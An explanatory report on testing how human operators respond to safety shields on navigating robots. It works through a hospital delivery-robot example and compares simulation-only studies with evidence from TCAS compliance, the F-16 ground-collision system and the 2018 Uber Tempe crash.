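# Human-in-the-loop evaluation of shielded robots: testing how operators respond to safety interventions in navigation

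## Shields, operators and what counts as a human-in-the-loop test

A shield is a software layer between whatever steers a robot and the robot's motors. It checks each command against a stated safety requirement, such as never touching a person or a wall, and blocks or changes commands that would break it. Each block or change is an intervention. Engineers fit shields to robots that drive themselves and to machines that people steer, and a person usually has some part in operating both. Human-in-the-loop evaluation puts real people in that role and records whether they accept the shield's interventions, cancel them, misread them or come to depend on them. Many studies of shields for robot navigation run in simulation with nobody at the controls, so they provide no evidence about these responses.

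The device existed before it was called a shield, and it has several other names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, lists "safety filter", "active safety", "sandboxing" and "emergency braking" among them. The word "shield" came into robot learning from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took an earlier idea of Bloem and others, a component that enforces safety properties on a running system, and applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and may try something dangerous. The paper describes a preemptive shield, which gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, and a post-posed shield, which checks the action the learner has chosen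 and replaces it only if it is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) keeps this division and lets the user of a post-posed shield pick the replacement, such as braking.

A shield for a person using a joystick will nearly always be post-posed, since the person can push the joystick in any direction, safe or not. A touch screen that greyed out unsafe destinations would be a preemptive shield for a human.

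### How a shield handles a command

When a command arrives, the shield reads the robot's current position, speed and distance to obstacles. It uses a model of the robot to predict where the command would leave it at the next check, then tests whether the robot could still stay safe from there. The shield passes the command unchanged if the robot could, and otherwise substitutes a different one.

The third step needs care because a robot can satisfy the requirement and still be unable to avoid violating it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it still satisfies the requirement, but no driver or controller can prevent the crash. The safe set is the smaller set of states from which some available action keeps the requirement satisfied from then on. A shield has to keep the robot inside the safe set,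 so it has to act well before anything looks wrong.

The running example from here on is an indoor delivery robot that carries supplies along a hospital corridor. Its numbers are illustrative. The robot travels at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 2.25/2 = 1.125 m. If a trolley is 1.125 m ahead, full braking just avoids contact. If the trolley is any closer, contact is unavoidable. If the shield checks ten times a second, the robot covers 0.15 m between checks, so the shield must intervene at any gap below 1.275 m. Otherwise, the robot would be too close to stop by the next check.

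What it does at that point depends on its form. A switching shield passes every command until the robot is about to leave the safe set and then hands control to a fallback, here braking to a stop. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. A correcting shield instead solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise (u − u_cmd)², subject to dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

Here u_cmd is the commanded acceleration, u is the acceleration the robot executes, and h measures the safety margin. For the delivery robot, h can be 2ad − v², where d is the gap to the obstacle, so h is zero exactly when the gap equals the stopping distance. The constant γ sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. The constraint then limits the executed acceleration to at most γh/(2v) − a.

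With γ set to an arbitrary 2 per second and a command to hold speed, the correcting shield starts braking when the gap is 1.875 m. The table compares the two forms when an obstacle appears at various distances in front of a robot moving at full speed, for example when someone wheels a trolley out of a doorway.

| Gap when the obstacle appears | Switching shield | Correcting shield |
|---|---|---|
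| 2.0 m | no intervention | no intervention |
| 1.5 m | no intervention | brakes at 0.5 m/s² |
| 1.2 m | brakes at 1.0 m/s² | brakes at 0.9 m/s² |
| 1.125 m | brakes at 1.0 m/s² | brakes at 1.0 m/s² |

Operators therefore experience the same requirement quite differently under the two shields. The switching shield does nothing at first, then takes full control. The correcting shield intervenes earlier, more often and more gently, perhaps so gently that an operator attributes the slowing to the robot's motors. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), which describes a correcting filter built for human racing drivers, notes that a correcting shield gives up some freedom of movement for smoothness, because the safe set it protects is generally smaller than the largest possible one.

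Switching shields also differ in when they return control. An unlatched shield returns it as soon as the danger condition clears, which can make the robot switch repeatedly between the command and the fallback. A latched shield holds the fallback until a separate release condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues mention several such conditions, including a human operator handing control back after assessing the problem. In a design with that condition, the operator's judgement is part of the safety mechanism.

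Some authors use "shield" more narrowly. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) separates shielding from Simplex because a shield lets the controlled program pick any safe action, while Simplex imposes one particular substitute. The wider sense is more useful for a trial with operators, who have to deal with both. The paper's method computes the safety of a service robot's next choices while the robot is still travelling down a corridor. Because the computation has no guaranteed time limit, the robot must be able to wait at the end of the corridor. To a remote operator, that pause could look just like a stop for a hazard.

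### Interventions that nobody needed

A shield's intervention is justified if the robot would have broken the safety requirement without it, and unnecessary if nothing unsafe would have happened. Even a shield with perfect sensors and a correct model can intervene unnecessarily.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, trace this to the way many shields check commands. The shield predicts whether the fallback would succeed and uses the answer as a proxy for whether the commanded motion is safe. Suppose the delivery robot is 1.2 m from a parked trolley and about to swerve round it. The swerve would clear the trolley easily, but the fallback is to brake in a straight line. If the robot took one more step at full speed and then braked, it would hit the trolley, so the shield brakes at once.

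Kim and colleagues compare methods by their filter-inactive sets, the states in which the shield leaves the command alone. Model predictive shielding, a switching method, tests a single plan, which is to follow the command until the next check and then switch to the fallback. Gatekeeper tests many switching times and keeps the latest one that works, so it can find that swerving for a second and then braking is safe. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the command alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others. Operators of two robots with the same motors, fallback and safety requirement can therefore face different numbers of unnecessary stops.

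To test "swerve for a second, then brake", gatekeeper has to simulate the controller's next second. If the controller is a program, the shield can run it ahead. If a person is steering, the shield would have to assume something about their next second of input, for instance that they hold the stick still. This suggests that intervention rates measured with a program in control may not carry over to a person, even with the same shield.

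### Who can override what

A driving operator steers the robot, directly or remotely, and the shield corrects that person's commands. The best-documented example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter jet, which takes over when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues recount how in May 2016 it recovered a jet whose student pilot had passed out in a hard turn. A conscious operator who thinks the shield is wrong is a harder case. To allow for this, the system's requirements state that the pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, switch the system off and select the level of protection.

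A supervising operator watches a robot that drives itself, and can redirect it, take over or release it after a stop. Hobbs and colleagues list other powers a supervisor may have, including turning the shield off, changing its sensitivity and triggering the fallback by hand. An operator who takes over becomes a driving operator mid-task, often with little time to look around first. A trial should record the operator's role at each intervention.

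Bystanders share the corridor with the robot but cannot command it. They can still cause interventions and put the robot outside its safe set, even when nobody has issued a bad command. If somebody steps out 1 m ahead of the delivery robot while it is travelling at full speed, the shield brakes fully, but the robot is still moving at 0.5 m/s when it reaches them. Bystanders bear much of the risk of an operator's mistake, but their behaviour is studied separately from the operator's.

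An override is any act by which an operator cancels, defeats or works around an intervention, such as pressing the off switch or edging past an obstacle at an angle the shield happens to permit. An override is wrongful if the intervention was justified.

Overrides matter so much because a shield's safety proof does not cover them. As Hobbs and colleagues state it, the guarantee holds regardless of the primary controller, which issues the commands and could be a neural network or a tired human. Commands that pass through the shield therefore need no safety testing with people, as long as the model of the robot and its surroundings is accurate. But the off switch, the sensitivity setting and the release button change the shield itself, and the proof assumes that nobody touches them. The proof also does not cover whether the work gets done or whether the operator will tolerate the robot for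 a whole shift.

The delivery robot has a latched switching shield whose fallback is braking to a stop. The shield adds half a metre of buffer, so a robot that meets a stationary obstacle at full speed stops 0.5 to 0.65 m short of it. A remote operator sees the camera picture and can release the shield, which then ignores the object that caused the stop for five seconds while the robot moves off at up to 0.5 m/s. The designers included the release because a reflection in a polished floor would otherwise strand the robot. Releasing the shield is correct if the object is a reflection, and refusing to do so delays the delivery. If the object is a child sitting on the floor, the release is a wrongful override, and the robot reaches the child in little more than a second.

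### Four things that go by nearly the same name

Human-in-the-loop evaluation here means a test in which real people operate or supervise the system, whether the robot is physical or simulated. Oh and colleagues ran such a test, in which 83 people drove a simulated racing car with a wheel and pedals. A test in which a physical delivery robot runs up and down an empty corridor while an engineer logs its stops does not qualify, because nobody is doing the operator's job.

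Hardware-in-the-loop testing has a similar name but a different purpose. Engineers connect the robot's real computer or motor controller to a simulated environment to find timing and electronic faults that a pure simulation would miss. This can show that the delivery robot's release signal reaches the brakes within 50 milliseconds, but not whether anyone should have sent the signal.

Simulated operators are programs that stand in for a person's commands or decisions. One might release the robot three seconds after every stop, or release it wrongly one time in twenty. These programs are useful for estimating how much damage a given error rate would do, but someone has to choose that rate. The phrase "human in the loop" sometimes covers work of this general kind. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), for example, has a section called "Human-in-the-Loop Safety" about how control engineers and AI researchers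 model human interaction. The control engineers mainly use game theory, which represents the human as a player in a set of equations.

The fourth usage comes from machine learning, where people label training data or guide a program as it learns. Alshiekh and colleagues describe earlier work in which a human teacher suggests safe actions to a learning program or adjusts its reward, and they compare their shield to such a teacher. These people influence what the robot does, but nobody measures how they respond to an intervention, and they may never see the finished robot.

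Some studies are borderline. If participants watch recorded clips of the delivery robot stopping and rate how sensible each stop was, they provide human judgments but do not operate the robot or affect what it does. A demonstration in which the shield's own programmer holds the release button technically meets the definition, but it shows very little about how a hospital porter on a night shift, who does not know where the safe set ends, would respond.

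## What a simulation-only study shows and what it leaves open

In a simulation-only study, a program does the hospital porter's job or nobody does it. The study can still provide good evidence about the shield, but how widely that evidence applies depends on what issued the commands, what represented the people near the robot, and whether anything in the test could cancel an intervention. These details are worth finding before looking at any collision rate.

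### Where the people were in five studies

Pranger and Könighofer tested their shielding software in MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds for training learning programs. In one world, the program has to cross slippery tiles beside lava. In the other, it has to reach a goal without being caught by a second program that patrols the route. The results average five training runs per setting. On the slippery tiles, the unshielded program reached a reasonable score but fell into the lava throughout training, while the shielded programs fell in only a few times. No person took part, and no program simulated an operator. The software also generates the shield's model from the same definition as the grid world, so the two match, and the test could not have revealed problems caused by a wrong model.

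A model can stop matching the world when its information arrives late. Cano Córdoba (2025) built shields that account for this delay in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*. In the first experiment, a simulated robot collects treasures on a grid while a simulated child chases it, partly at random, and the shield has to keep them from colliding. Each figure is an average over 100 games of 2,000 steps. With up-to-date information, one version of the shield intervened 85 times a game and the robot collected about 41 treasures. When the information was three steps old, interventions rose to about 123 and treasures fell to 27.5, because the shield had to rule out every square the child could have reached since the last observation. By the same reasoning, a slow sensor on the delivery robot would give its operator more stops to judge, even if the corridor were no more dangerous.

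Cano Córdoba then moved the delayed shields to CARLA, a driving simulator, and made its standard driver program more reckless. At an uncontrolled junction, the shields prevented every collision with the other car. With longer delays, they braked earlier and switched on and off more often within a single approach. Cano Córdoba warns that excessive caution can erode users' trust. This is plausible, but the experiments had no users, so a trial with users would need to test it.

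A later chapter of the thesis compares a shield with automatic emergency braking in a simulated car park. The emergency brake uses only the expected time to collision. The shield overrules an accelerator or brake command when the chance of avoiding a pedestrian falls too far below the best chance available. The comparison is useful because a shield that is only better than no protection may add little to a vehicle that already has emergency brakes. The stated aim was to show that the shield is gentler. A simulator can record how hard a car brakes, but there was no passenger to feel it and no remote operator who might wonder why the car had slowed. The pedestrians in the shield's model also move oddly. They choose each step at random, regardless of the last one, and by the thesis's formula an adult averages 2.8 m/s, about twice a normal walking pace. How often such a shield intervenes in simulation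 is therefore a poor guide to how often it would do so around real pedestrians.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used more realistic walkers in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*. Their shield is a neural network that receives only camera images, the robot's speed and the current command. They trained it to copy a second shield that had access to the simulator's exact positions. Three navigation programs drove a simulated robot through three photorealistic scenes, with 100 trials for each combination. With the shield, the share of trials without collisions rose from 53.0% to 86.1%, and the share that ran out of time rose from 4.1% to 12.1%. The simulated walker followed the same path in a given trial whichever shield was running, so it could not step aside for the robot or hesitate in front of it.

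Yoo and colleagues tested the shield in simulation and in 180 episodes on a physical robot. Summing their physical-robot results across scenes and programs gives 39 of 90 episodes without a collision when the shield was off and 71 of 90 when it was on. Collisions with people fell from 29 to 10. Five people took part, all as moving obstacles, and the same three programs drove the robot as in simulation. These trials support the claim that the shield transfers from simulated to real surroundings, but like the simulation, they did not test how operators respond to the shield's interventions.

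A simulated person can also be attached to the robot. Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, built a four-legged robot that leads its user by a rigid harness. To simulate the user, they recorded nine people walking with the robot, three of them blind or visually impaired and six sighted people in eye masks. They fitted a model in which the user lags behind each movement of the robot and then drifts back to a usual position:

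p_next = αp + (1 − α)p₀

Here p is the user's position relative to the robot just after the robot moves, p₀ is the usual relative position, and α sets how slowly the user catches up. The shield predicts where the robot and the user will be at the next step and blocks movements that would bring either into contact with something.

With ideal sensors, 92% of simulated episodes with the shield were collision-free, compared with 32% without it. With noisy sensors and the same style of training, the figures were 72% and 52%, a much smaller gain. The noisy result is the better guide to a real corridor. In both cases, the simulated user is a body on a harness and cannot let go, pull back or refuse to sidestep.

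Kim and colleagues also had one sighted person in an eye mask walk three indoor routes of 121 to 146 m with the physical robot. The user gave spoken directions, sometimes too early or too late, and finished every route without a collision. Of the five studies, this trial comes closest to testing a real operator. It shows that the system can work, but with one person on three routes, it gives almost no information about how often users would resist or misread the robot.

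*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) provides a useful contrast because its simulator experiments included 18 people. They used the keyboard to drive one car, while a program drove the other vehicle, the shielded robot. The abstract's description of the robot interacting with "both real and simulated humans" is therefore accurate, but the people did not operate the robot. The two vehicles met at a merge, a crossing and an unprotected left turn, and the participants were told to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot.

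With simulated drivers, the shielded robot was always safe, while a rival controller that had no shield and planned around the other car's predicted path had some unsafe runs. With real drivers, the rival was somewhat safer than the shielded robot, though slower. Inala and colleagues had tuned the shield to be as aggressive as it could be while remaining safe with the simulated drivers, and they say that more cautious settings would fix the problem. They may be right, but the simulation results had not shown that the settings needed changing. The real drivers were also only sharing the road with the robot, and an operator would have had far more ways to affect the result.

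Nobody seems to have published a count of how many shield studies include operators. Five examples are not enough to establish the proportion, so there is no support for claiming that most such studies include operators or that hardly any do.

### What simulation does better than a trial

Simulation can repeat an encounter thousands of times, which matters when collisions are rare. If a test produces no collisions in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a collision. A computer can do these overnight, whereas a volunteer completing 30 encounters an hour would need 100 hours.

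Simulation can also stage hazards that no ethics committee would allow with real people. For example, it can have a simulated child run out from behind a trolley 1 m in front of a moving robot, and repeat this 500 times at slightly different speeds.

The third advantage of simulation is that researchers can hold everything fixed except the feature they are testing. Yoo and colleagues removed one part of their shield, a margin for uncertainty about how fast the walker is moving, and reran identical trials. Collisions with the walker rose from 10.8% to 15.3%. Reliably detecting a difference of that size with independent trials would take about 875 trials in each group, and trials with people would also vary because no two volunteers walk the same way. Simulation is usually the better tool for choosing between two versions of a shield.

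### How an operator changes the collision rate

A short calculation shows why these strengths do not remove the need for operators. Call an encounter a hazard if it would end in a collision unless the shield or the operator acted. Then

collisions = h[(1 − d)(1 − m) + d·o·c]

where h is the number of hazards, d is the share the shield catches, m is the share of its misses that the operator rescues, o is the wrongful override rate, and c is the chance that such an override ends in a collision. The first term inside the brackets covers hazards that get past both the shield and the operator. The second covers hazards that the shield catches and the operator then lets through.

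Suppose there are 10 hazards in every 1,000 encounters and the shield catches 99% of them. With no operator, m and o are both zero, and the result is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 collisions. The table shows results with operators, using illustrative override rates and assuming that every wrongful override ends in a collision (c = 1).

| Case | d | m | o | Collisions per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
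| No operator | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Operator never rescues | 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Operator rescues half the misses | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Same, with half as many wrongful overrides | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Same as the third row, with a better shield | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

An operator who overrides 8% of justified interventions makes this robot collide more than eight times as often as it would with the shield and no operator, even if the operator catches half of the hazards the shield misses. This is because the shield misses only 0.1 hazards, which the operator could catch, but prevents 9.9 collisions, which the operator could undo. Cutting the shield's misses to a tenth would reduce total collisions only from 0.84 to 0.80, while halving the override rate would nearly halve them.

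The operator breaks even when o = m(1 − d)/(d·c). With the third row's values for d, m and c, this is about 0.5%, or one wrongful override in roughly 200 justified interventions. Even an operator who rescued every miss would break even at only about 1%. The break-even rate is higher if overrides are less dangerous. If only one wrongful override in ten ends in a collision, the third row's value drops to 0.13, which is still worse than having no operator. The break-even rate is also higher if the shield is poor, which makes the case for giving people authority over it much stronger. At d = 0.9 and c = 1, an operator who rescues half the misses breaks even at an override rate of 5.6%.

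The formula treats its terms as fixed and independent, but operators' behavior may well link them. An operator who trusts the shield might drive faster past doorways, raising h from 10 to 15 and the third row from 0.84 to 1.26. A careful operator who slows down at the doors would lower both. The override rate might also rise after a morning of unnecessary stops, which the formula doesn't include. Researchers could look for such patterns in field records from systems already in service.

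Simulation can estimate d if the model is good, and it can estimate c by releasing the shield at chosen moments and seeing what the robot hits. It can estimate h only for the programmed mix of encounters. Estimating m and o requires either data from people or assumptions about them.

### If the shield is safe for every command

The strongest argument against testing with operators is that a proven shield keeps the robot safe for every possible command, including human ones, so such tests would add nothing to the safety case.

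The logic is valid for commands that pass through the shield, and a simulation can send worse commands than any volunteer would. Yoo and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on their physical robot, commanding it to drive straight ahead at 0.75 m/s regardless of obstacles. The filter stopped the robot for people crossing and steered it away from walls. This demonstration doesn't prove that the filter is safe, since the filter is a learned imitation and the robot still collided in about 14% of the simulated trials with it.

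When a shield does have a safety proof, some tests with operators can be unnecessary. If the delivery robot had no release button and its corridor contained only stationary obstacles that its sensors detected correctly, the proof would show that an operator cannot steer it into a wall. Testing this with volunteers would add little.

Könighofer and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only in the absence of uncertainty and only "as long as the shield is used". An operator who presses the release button breaks the second condition, so the argument assumes that o is zero in the risk formula. Designers can make that true by removing the button, but then somebody would have to fetch the robot whenever it stopped for a reflection.

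Könighofer and colleagues trained programs to play a two-player version of the game Snake, some with a shield and some without. In most experiments, the programs trained with a shield learned to play less safely. The shield had blocked their bad moves, so training had not exposed them to the consequences. Penalising the programs for blocked moves did not reliably fix this. People learn differently from game-playing programs, and a driver who feels the robot brake gets more information than a program whose move is simply blocked. Even so, a shield can keep every command safe and leave its operator less prepared for when it is switched off.

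The other condition fails when the model is wrong. The shield that Inala and colleagues built assumes that the other driver may do anything at first but, once unable to guarantee safety, will brake at no less than half the robot's braking rate. The proof therefore covers every command to the robot but only some responses by the human. Cano Córdoba points out that if the real world reaches a state missing from the shield's model, the shield's behaviour is undefined. In the car-park design, each nearby pedestrian gets a separate shield. If avoiding one pedestrian requires the car to accelerate and avoiding another requires it to brake, no safe command remains. The thesis reports that this never happened in its experiments, but that result covers only the situations tested.

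Human operators affect how often a shielded robot collides, even if they never use an override, because their commands determine where it goes. Suppose the delivery robot's sensors miss glass doors. A route planner that keeps to the main corridor may never meet one, while a porter taking a short cut through a ward may meet several a day. The porter would then have more collisions, even though the shield checks every command from both. A shield that learns from examples may also lack examples of some human commands. Yoo and colleagues took their training commands from three navigation programs and from random changes to those programs' output. These may not include a human driver's habits, such as nudging the stick back and forth to test whether the robot is stuck.

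Finally, a robot can meet its safety requirement by stopping, even if somebody else then has to move it. In one of Inala and colleagues' simulated tasks, the first version of the shield sometimes stopped the robot in the middle of a junction, and the run counted as safe because the robot had hit nothing. After they changed the fallback so that the robot cleared the junction before braking, it no longer stopped there. The timeouts in the camera study raise a similar issue. On the physical robot, they rose from 2 in 90 episodes without the shield to 9 in 90 with it. In an experiment, a timeout ends the run and a researcher resets the robot, but in a hospital an operator has to work out what happened and drive the robot away, perhaps after paying it no attention for ten minutes.

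Given this argument, a trial with people does not need to test whether their steering can defeat an accurate shield that they cannot switch off. The trial can concentrate on releases, recoveries and routes through places where the model is wrong, which the argument does not cover.

### What a simulated operator can stand in for

Simulating the operator as well would be one way to avoid a trial, but the guide-robot experiments show that even a simple physical response is hard to simulate. When Kim and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all nine people instead of a separate set for each, the prediction error rose by 43%. This error was larger than that of a cruder model, with no lag, fitted to each person separately. People differed in where they stood and in how quickly they followed a turn, so an average user described none of them well.

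The choice of simulated person also changed the robot's score. A controller trained with the crude model scored 5.96 when tested with the same model and 4.27 when tested with the one that lags. A controller trained with the lagging model also did worse when tested with the crude one. Designers who use the same simulated person to build and test a system therefore get the higher score. Inala and colleagues had tuned their shield on simulated drivers in this way before real drivers exposed the problem.

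All of this concerns how people walk and drive. Deciding whether to release a stopped robot is harder to model, because it depends on what the operator can see, what they believe caused the stop, how many false alarms they have had that day and who is waiting for the delivery. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their model struggles when a user pauses to chat with someone, and situations like that make up much of a hospital night shift.

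Data from real operators could improve such a model, provided that its designers test it on people whose data they did not use to fit it. Until then, a simulated operator is most useful for finding which assumptions matter. Designers can run the delivery robot with wrongful override rates from 0 to 20% and see where their conclusion changes. If it holds across the whole range, perhaps because the robot moves so slowly after a release that almost nobody gets hurt, a rough estimate from a small trial may be enough. If it changes at 0.5%, as in the calculation above, the safety of the system depends on the real override rate, which the simulation cannot measure.

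## Operator errors to test for, from systems already in service

Aircraft and cars have had automatic safety systems long enough for investigators to learn a good deal about what operators do with them. Records from these systems show which mistakes trained people make in real work and what the designers had expected instead, so a trial of a hospital robot can try to provoke the same mistakes. The trial can't take the robot's wrongful override rate from these records.

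### Pilots who ignore a collision warning

Aviation rules worldwide require large passenger and cargo aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tracks nearby traffic and, when it predicts a conflict, issues an instruction to climb, descend or level off, called a resolution advisory. The pilot normally has to fly the manoeuvre and can defeat the advisory by doing nothing, whereas the delivery robot's operator has to press a button to override the shield.

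TCAS times its advisories on the assumption that the pilot will react after 5 seconds and then accelerate vertically at 0.25 g, but pilots often respond differently. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (2018), cite a study of US radar data in which pilots complied with 41% of climb advisories and 59% of descend advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) provides newer figures from EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, based on 12 months of radar recordings from western and central Europe.

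The responses were scored in two ways. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory. This is harsh because a level aircraft needs 3.1 seconds at the assumed acceleration to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, so a pilot who reacts after exactly 5 seconds is still slightly short at 8. Method B compares the change in vertical speed with the change the assumed pilot could have made by then.

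| Response 8 seconds after the advisory | Method A (1,032 advisories) | Method B (894 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | no separate category | 9% |
| Opposite to the instruction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

The share of pilots who apparently flew the wrong way falls from 34% under Method A to 1% under Method B. Of the 348 responses that Method A classes as opposite, 315 were to level-off advisories. An aircraft that was climbing fast may still be climbing 8 seconds after TCAS tells the pilot to level off, even if the pilot has begun to slow the climb. Method A classes this response as opposite, while Method B takes the slowing into account. The two methods' totals differ because Method B's headline figures leave out some level-off advisories, but this does not explain the fall. Michalski and Drozdowski also break down the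 Method B results by whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending, and those figures add up to 561 followed and 10 opposite out of 1,029, again 55% and 1%. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add Method B indicators to its flight-data dashboard in 2025.

A trial of the delivery robot could go wrong in the same way. When the shield brakes, an operator who is driving is still pushing the stick forward and may take half a second to ease off. A researcher who samples the stick too early would count people who were about to comply as resisting. It is safer to score how the input changes after the intervention, allowing for a reaction time fixed before anyone sees the data.

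Even under Method B, pilots followed only 44 of 148 climb advisories. Pilots in level flight did particularly badly. Of the 38 told to climb or descend, 24 made no measurable response. First reactions also tended to last. Among climb advisories still active at 12 seconds, 78% of pilots were responding as they had at 8 seconds. These results suggest testing interventions that arrive when the operator sees nothing wrong, and checking whether operators who misread the first second or two ever recover.

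Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, summarised in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, respondents said 15% of advisories were not followed, mainly because the pilot had seen the other aircraft (45%). The 15% is far below the radar figures, but pilots who responded weakly may count themselves as having complied, and only about 10% of responses under Method B were absent or opposite. The stated reason is harder to accept in full, because other aircraft should be easier to spot at low altitude, where closing speeds are lower, yet pilots also failed to follow many advisories at high altitude. A trial should therefore log what operators do as well as ask them why they did it.

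Some of this non-compliance is reasonable. US crews may decline an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and stay clear of it, or if they think complying would be dangerous. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories came while the aircraft were safely separated by the standard 500 feet. TCAS compliance rates are therefore not a substitute for wrongful override rates, which count only overrides of justified interventions.

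Londner and Moss used US radar data to estimate how likely pilots were to comply in different kinds of encounter, then simulated dangerous encounters using those estimates. When they gave every encounter the same average probability instead, the simulation underestimated the collision risk.

The same could happen with the delivery robot. Suppose half of 1,000 justified stops are for people standing in the corridor, who usually step aside, so that only one wrongful override in ten ends in a collision. The other half are for people sitting on the floor, whom the robot always hits after a wrongful override. If operators override 8% of both kinds of stop, there are 4 + 40 = 44 collisions. If they override 2% of the stops for standing people and 14% of those for seated people, who are harder to see, the average is still 8%, but there are 1 + 70 = 71 collisions. A trial should therefore report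 overrides separately for each kind of hazard.

Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that training improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. An automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climb" advisories, which send the aircraft up through the other's altitude. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. Because these two measures can give such different results for the same runs, evaluators need to specify in advance which one they will report.

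### Fighter pilots and needless recoveries

Unlike TCAS, the F-16's ground-collision system flies the recovery itself. Its designers had to allow for skilled pilots who fly near the ground on purpose. They set tight limits on nuisance activations (recoveries the pilot considers needless) and made the automatic pull-up resemble the manoeuvre a pilot would choose.

Pilots still fiercely resisted the system despite its potential to save lives, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide presentation on why pilots avoid automation. The presentation lists four confirmed saves and attributes pilots' trust to extensive pilot interviews and surveys, a transparent design and repeated redesign. Niedober et al. (2014) similarly attribute the system's success to its technical solutions and to strong alignment between the engineers and the test pilots.

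One weakness of this evidence for anyone planning a trial is who took part. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied experimental test pilots, whose job includes finding out how a new system behaves. According to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the research project ran from 2012 to 2014, and the Air Force integrated the system into its fleet in September 2014. Most of the work therefore came before ordinary squadrons had much experience of the system. A hospital would have the same problem if it tested its robot only with porters the engineers liked working with.

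The second weakness is that trust and saves do not measure how often pilots interrupt a recovery they needed. A pilot can easily call a justified recovery a nuisance, because a recovery that works leaves the aircraft undamaged and the pilot feeling there was never any danger. The delivery robot's operator is in the same position after every stop. Evaluators should ask operators in a trial whether each stop was necessary, then replay the encounter without the shield to check their answers. The stops that operators wrongly call unnecessary are the most likely to lead to wrongful overrides later.

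### The driver who was supposed to brake

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
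|---|---|---|
| 6 | drives at about 44 mph | looks down |
| 5.6 | detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | still looking down |
| 1.2 | recognises an emergency and suppresses braking, with no alert | still looking down |
| about 1 | continues to suppress braking | looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | disengages when the operator takes the wheel | begins to steer |

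Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. If the hazard remained and braking within the system's limits could still prevent a collision, the car would brake. If braking could not prevent one, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, because the designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. They relied on an operator with hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

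Over the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and her phone was streaming a television programme. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She had completed three weeks of training and driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier.

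About 19 minutes before the crash, the operator took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. If she had responded at the same speed, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would also have come too late. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid the pedestrian, according to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*. The design therefore depended on her watching the road through long periods when the car needed no help.

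The NTSB also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew from two operators to one and could check recordings of operators' behaviour but rarely did. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and added real-time monitoring of operators' attention.

The delivery robot trial should likewise measure how soon a supervising operator acts on a hazard that the shield has missed, when no alarm sounds and nothing has happened for half an hour. It should include long, dull stretches, because a ten-minute demonstration with a researcher standing beside the operator would probably overstate how quickly operators respond. The response should be timed from when the hazard becomes visible on the operator's screen.

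### Protection that someone has turned off

The Volvo in Tempe had factory-fitted emergency braking, but the system was inactive during the crash. Its designers assumed that the driver might react slowly. The system warns first and brakes only if the driver neither brakes nor steers away. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming ideal sensors and no reaction from the driver. The warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

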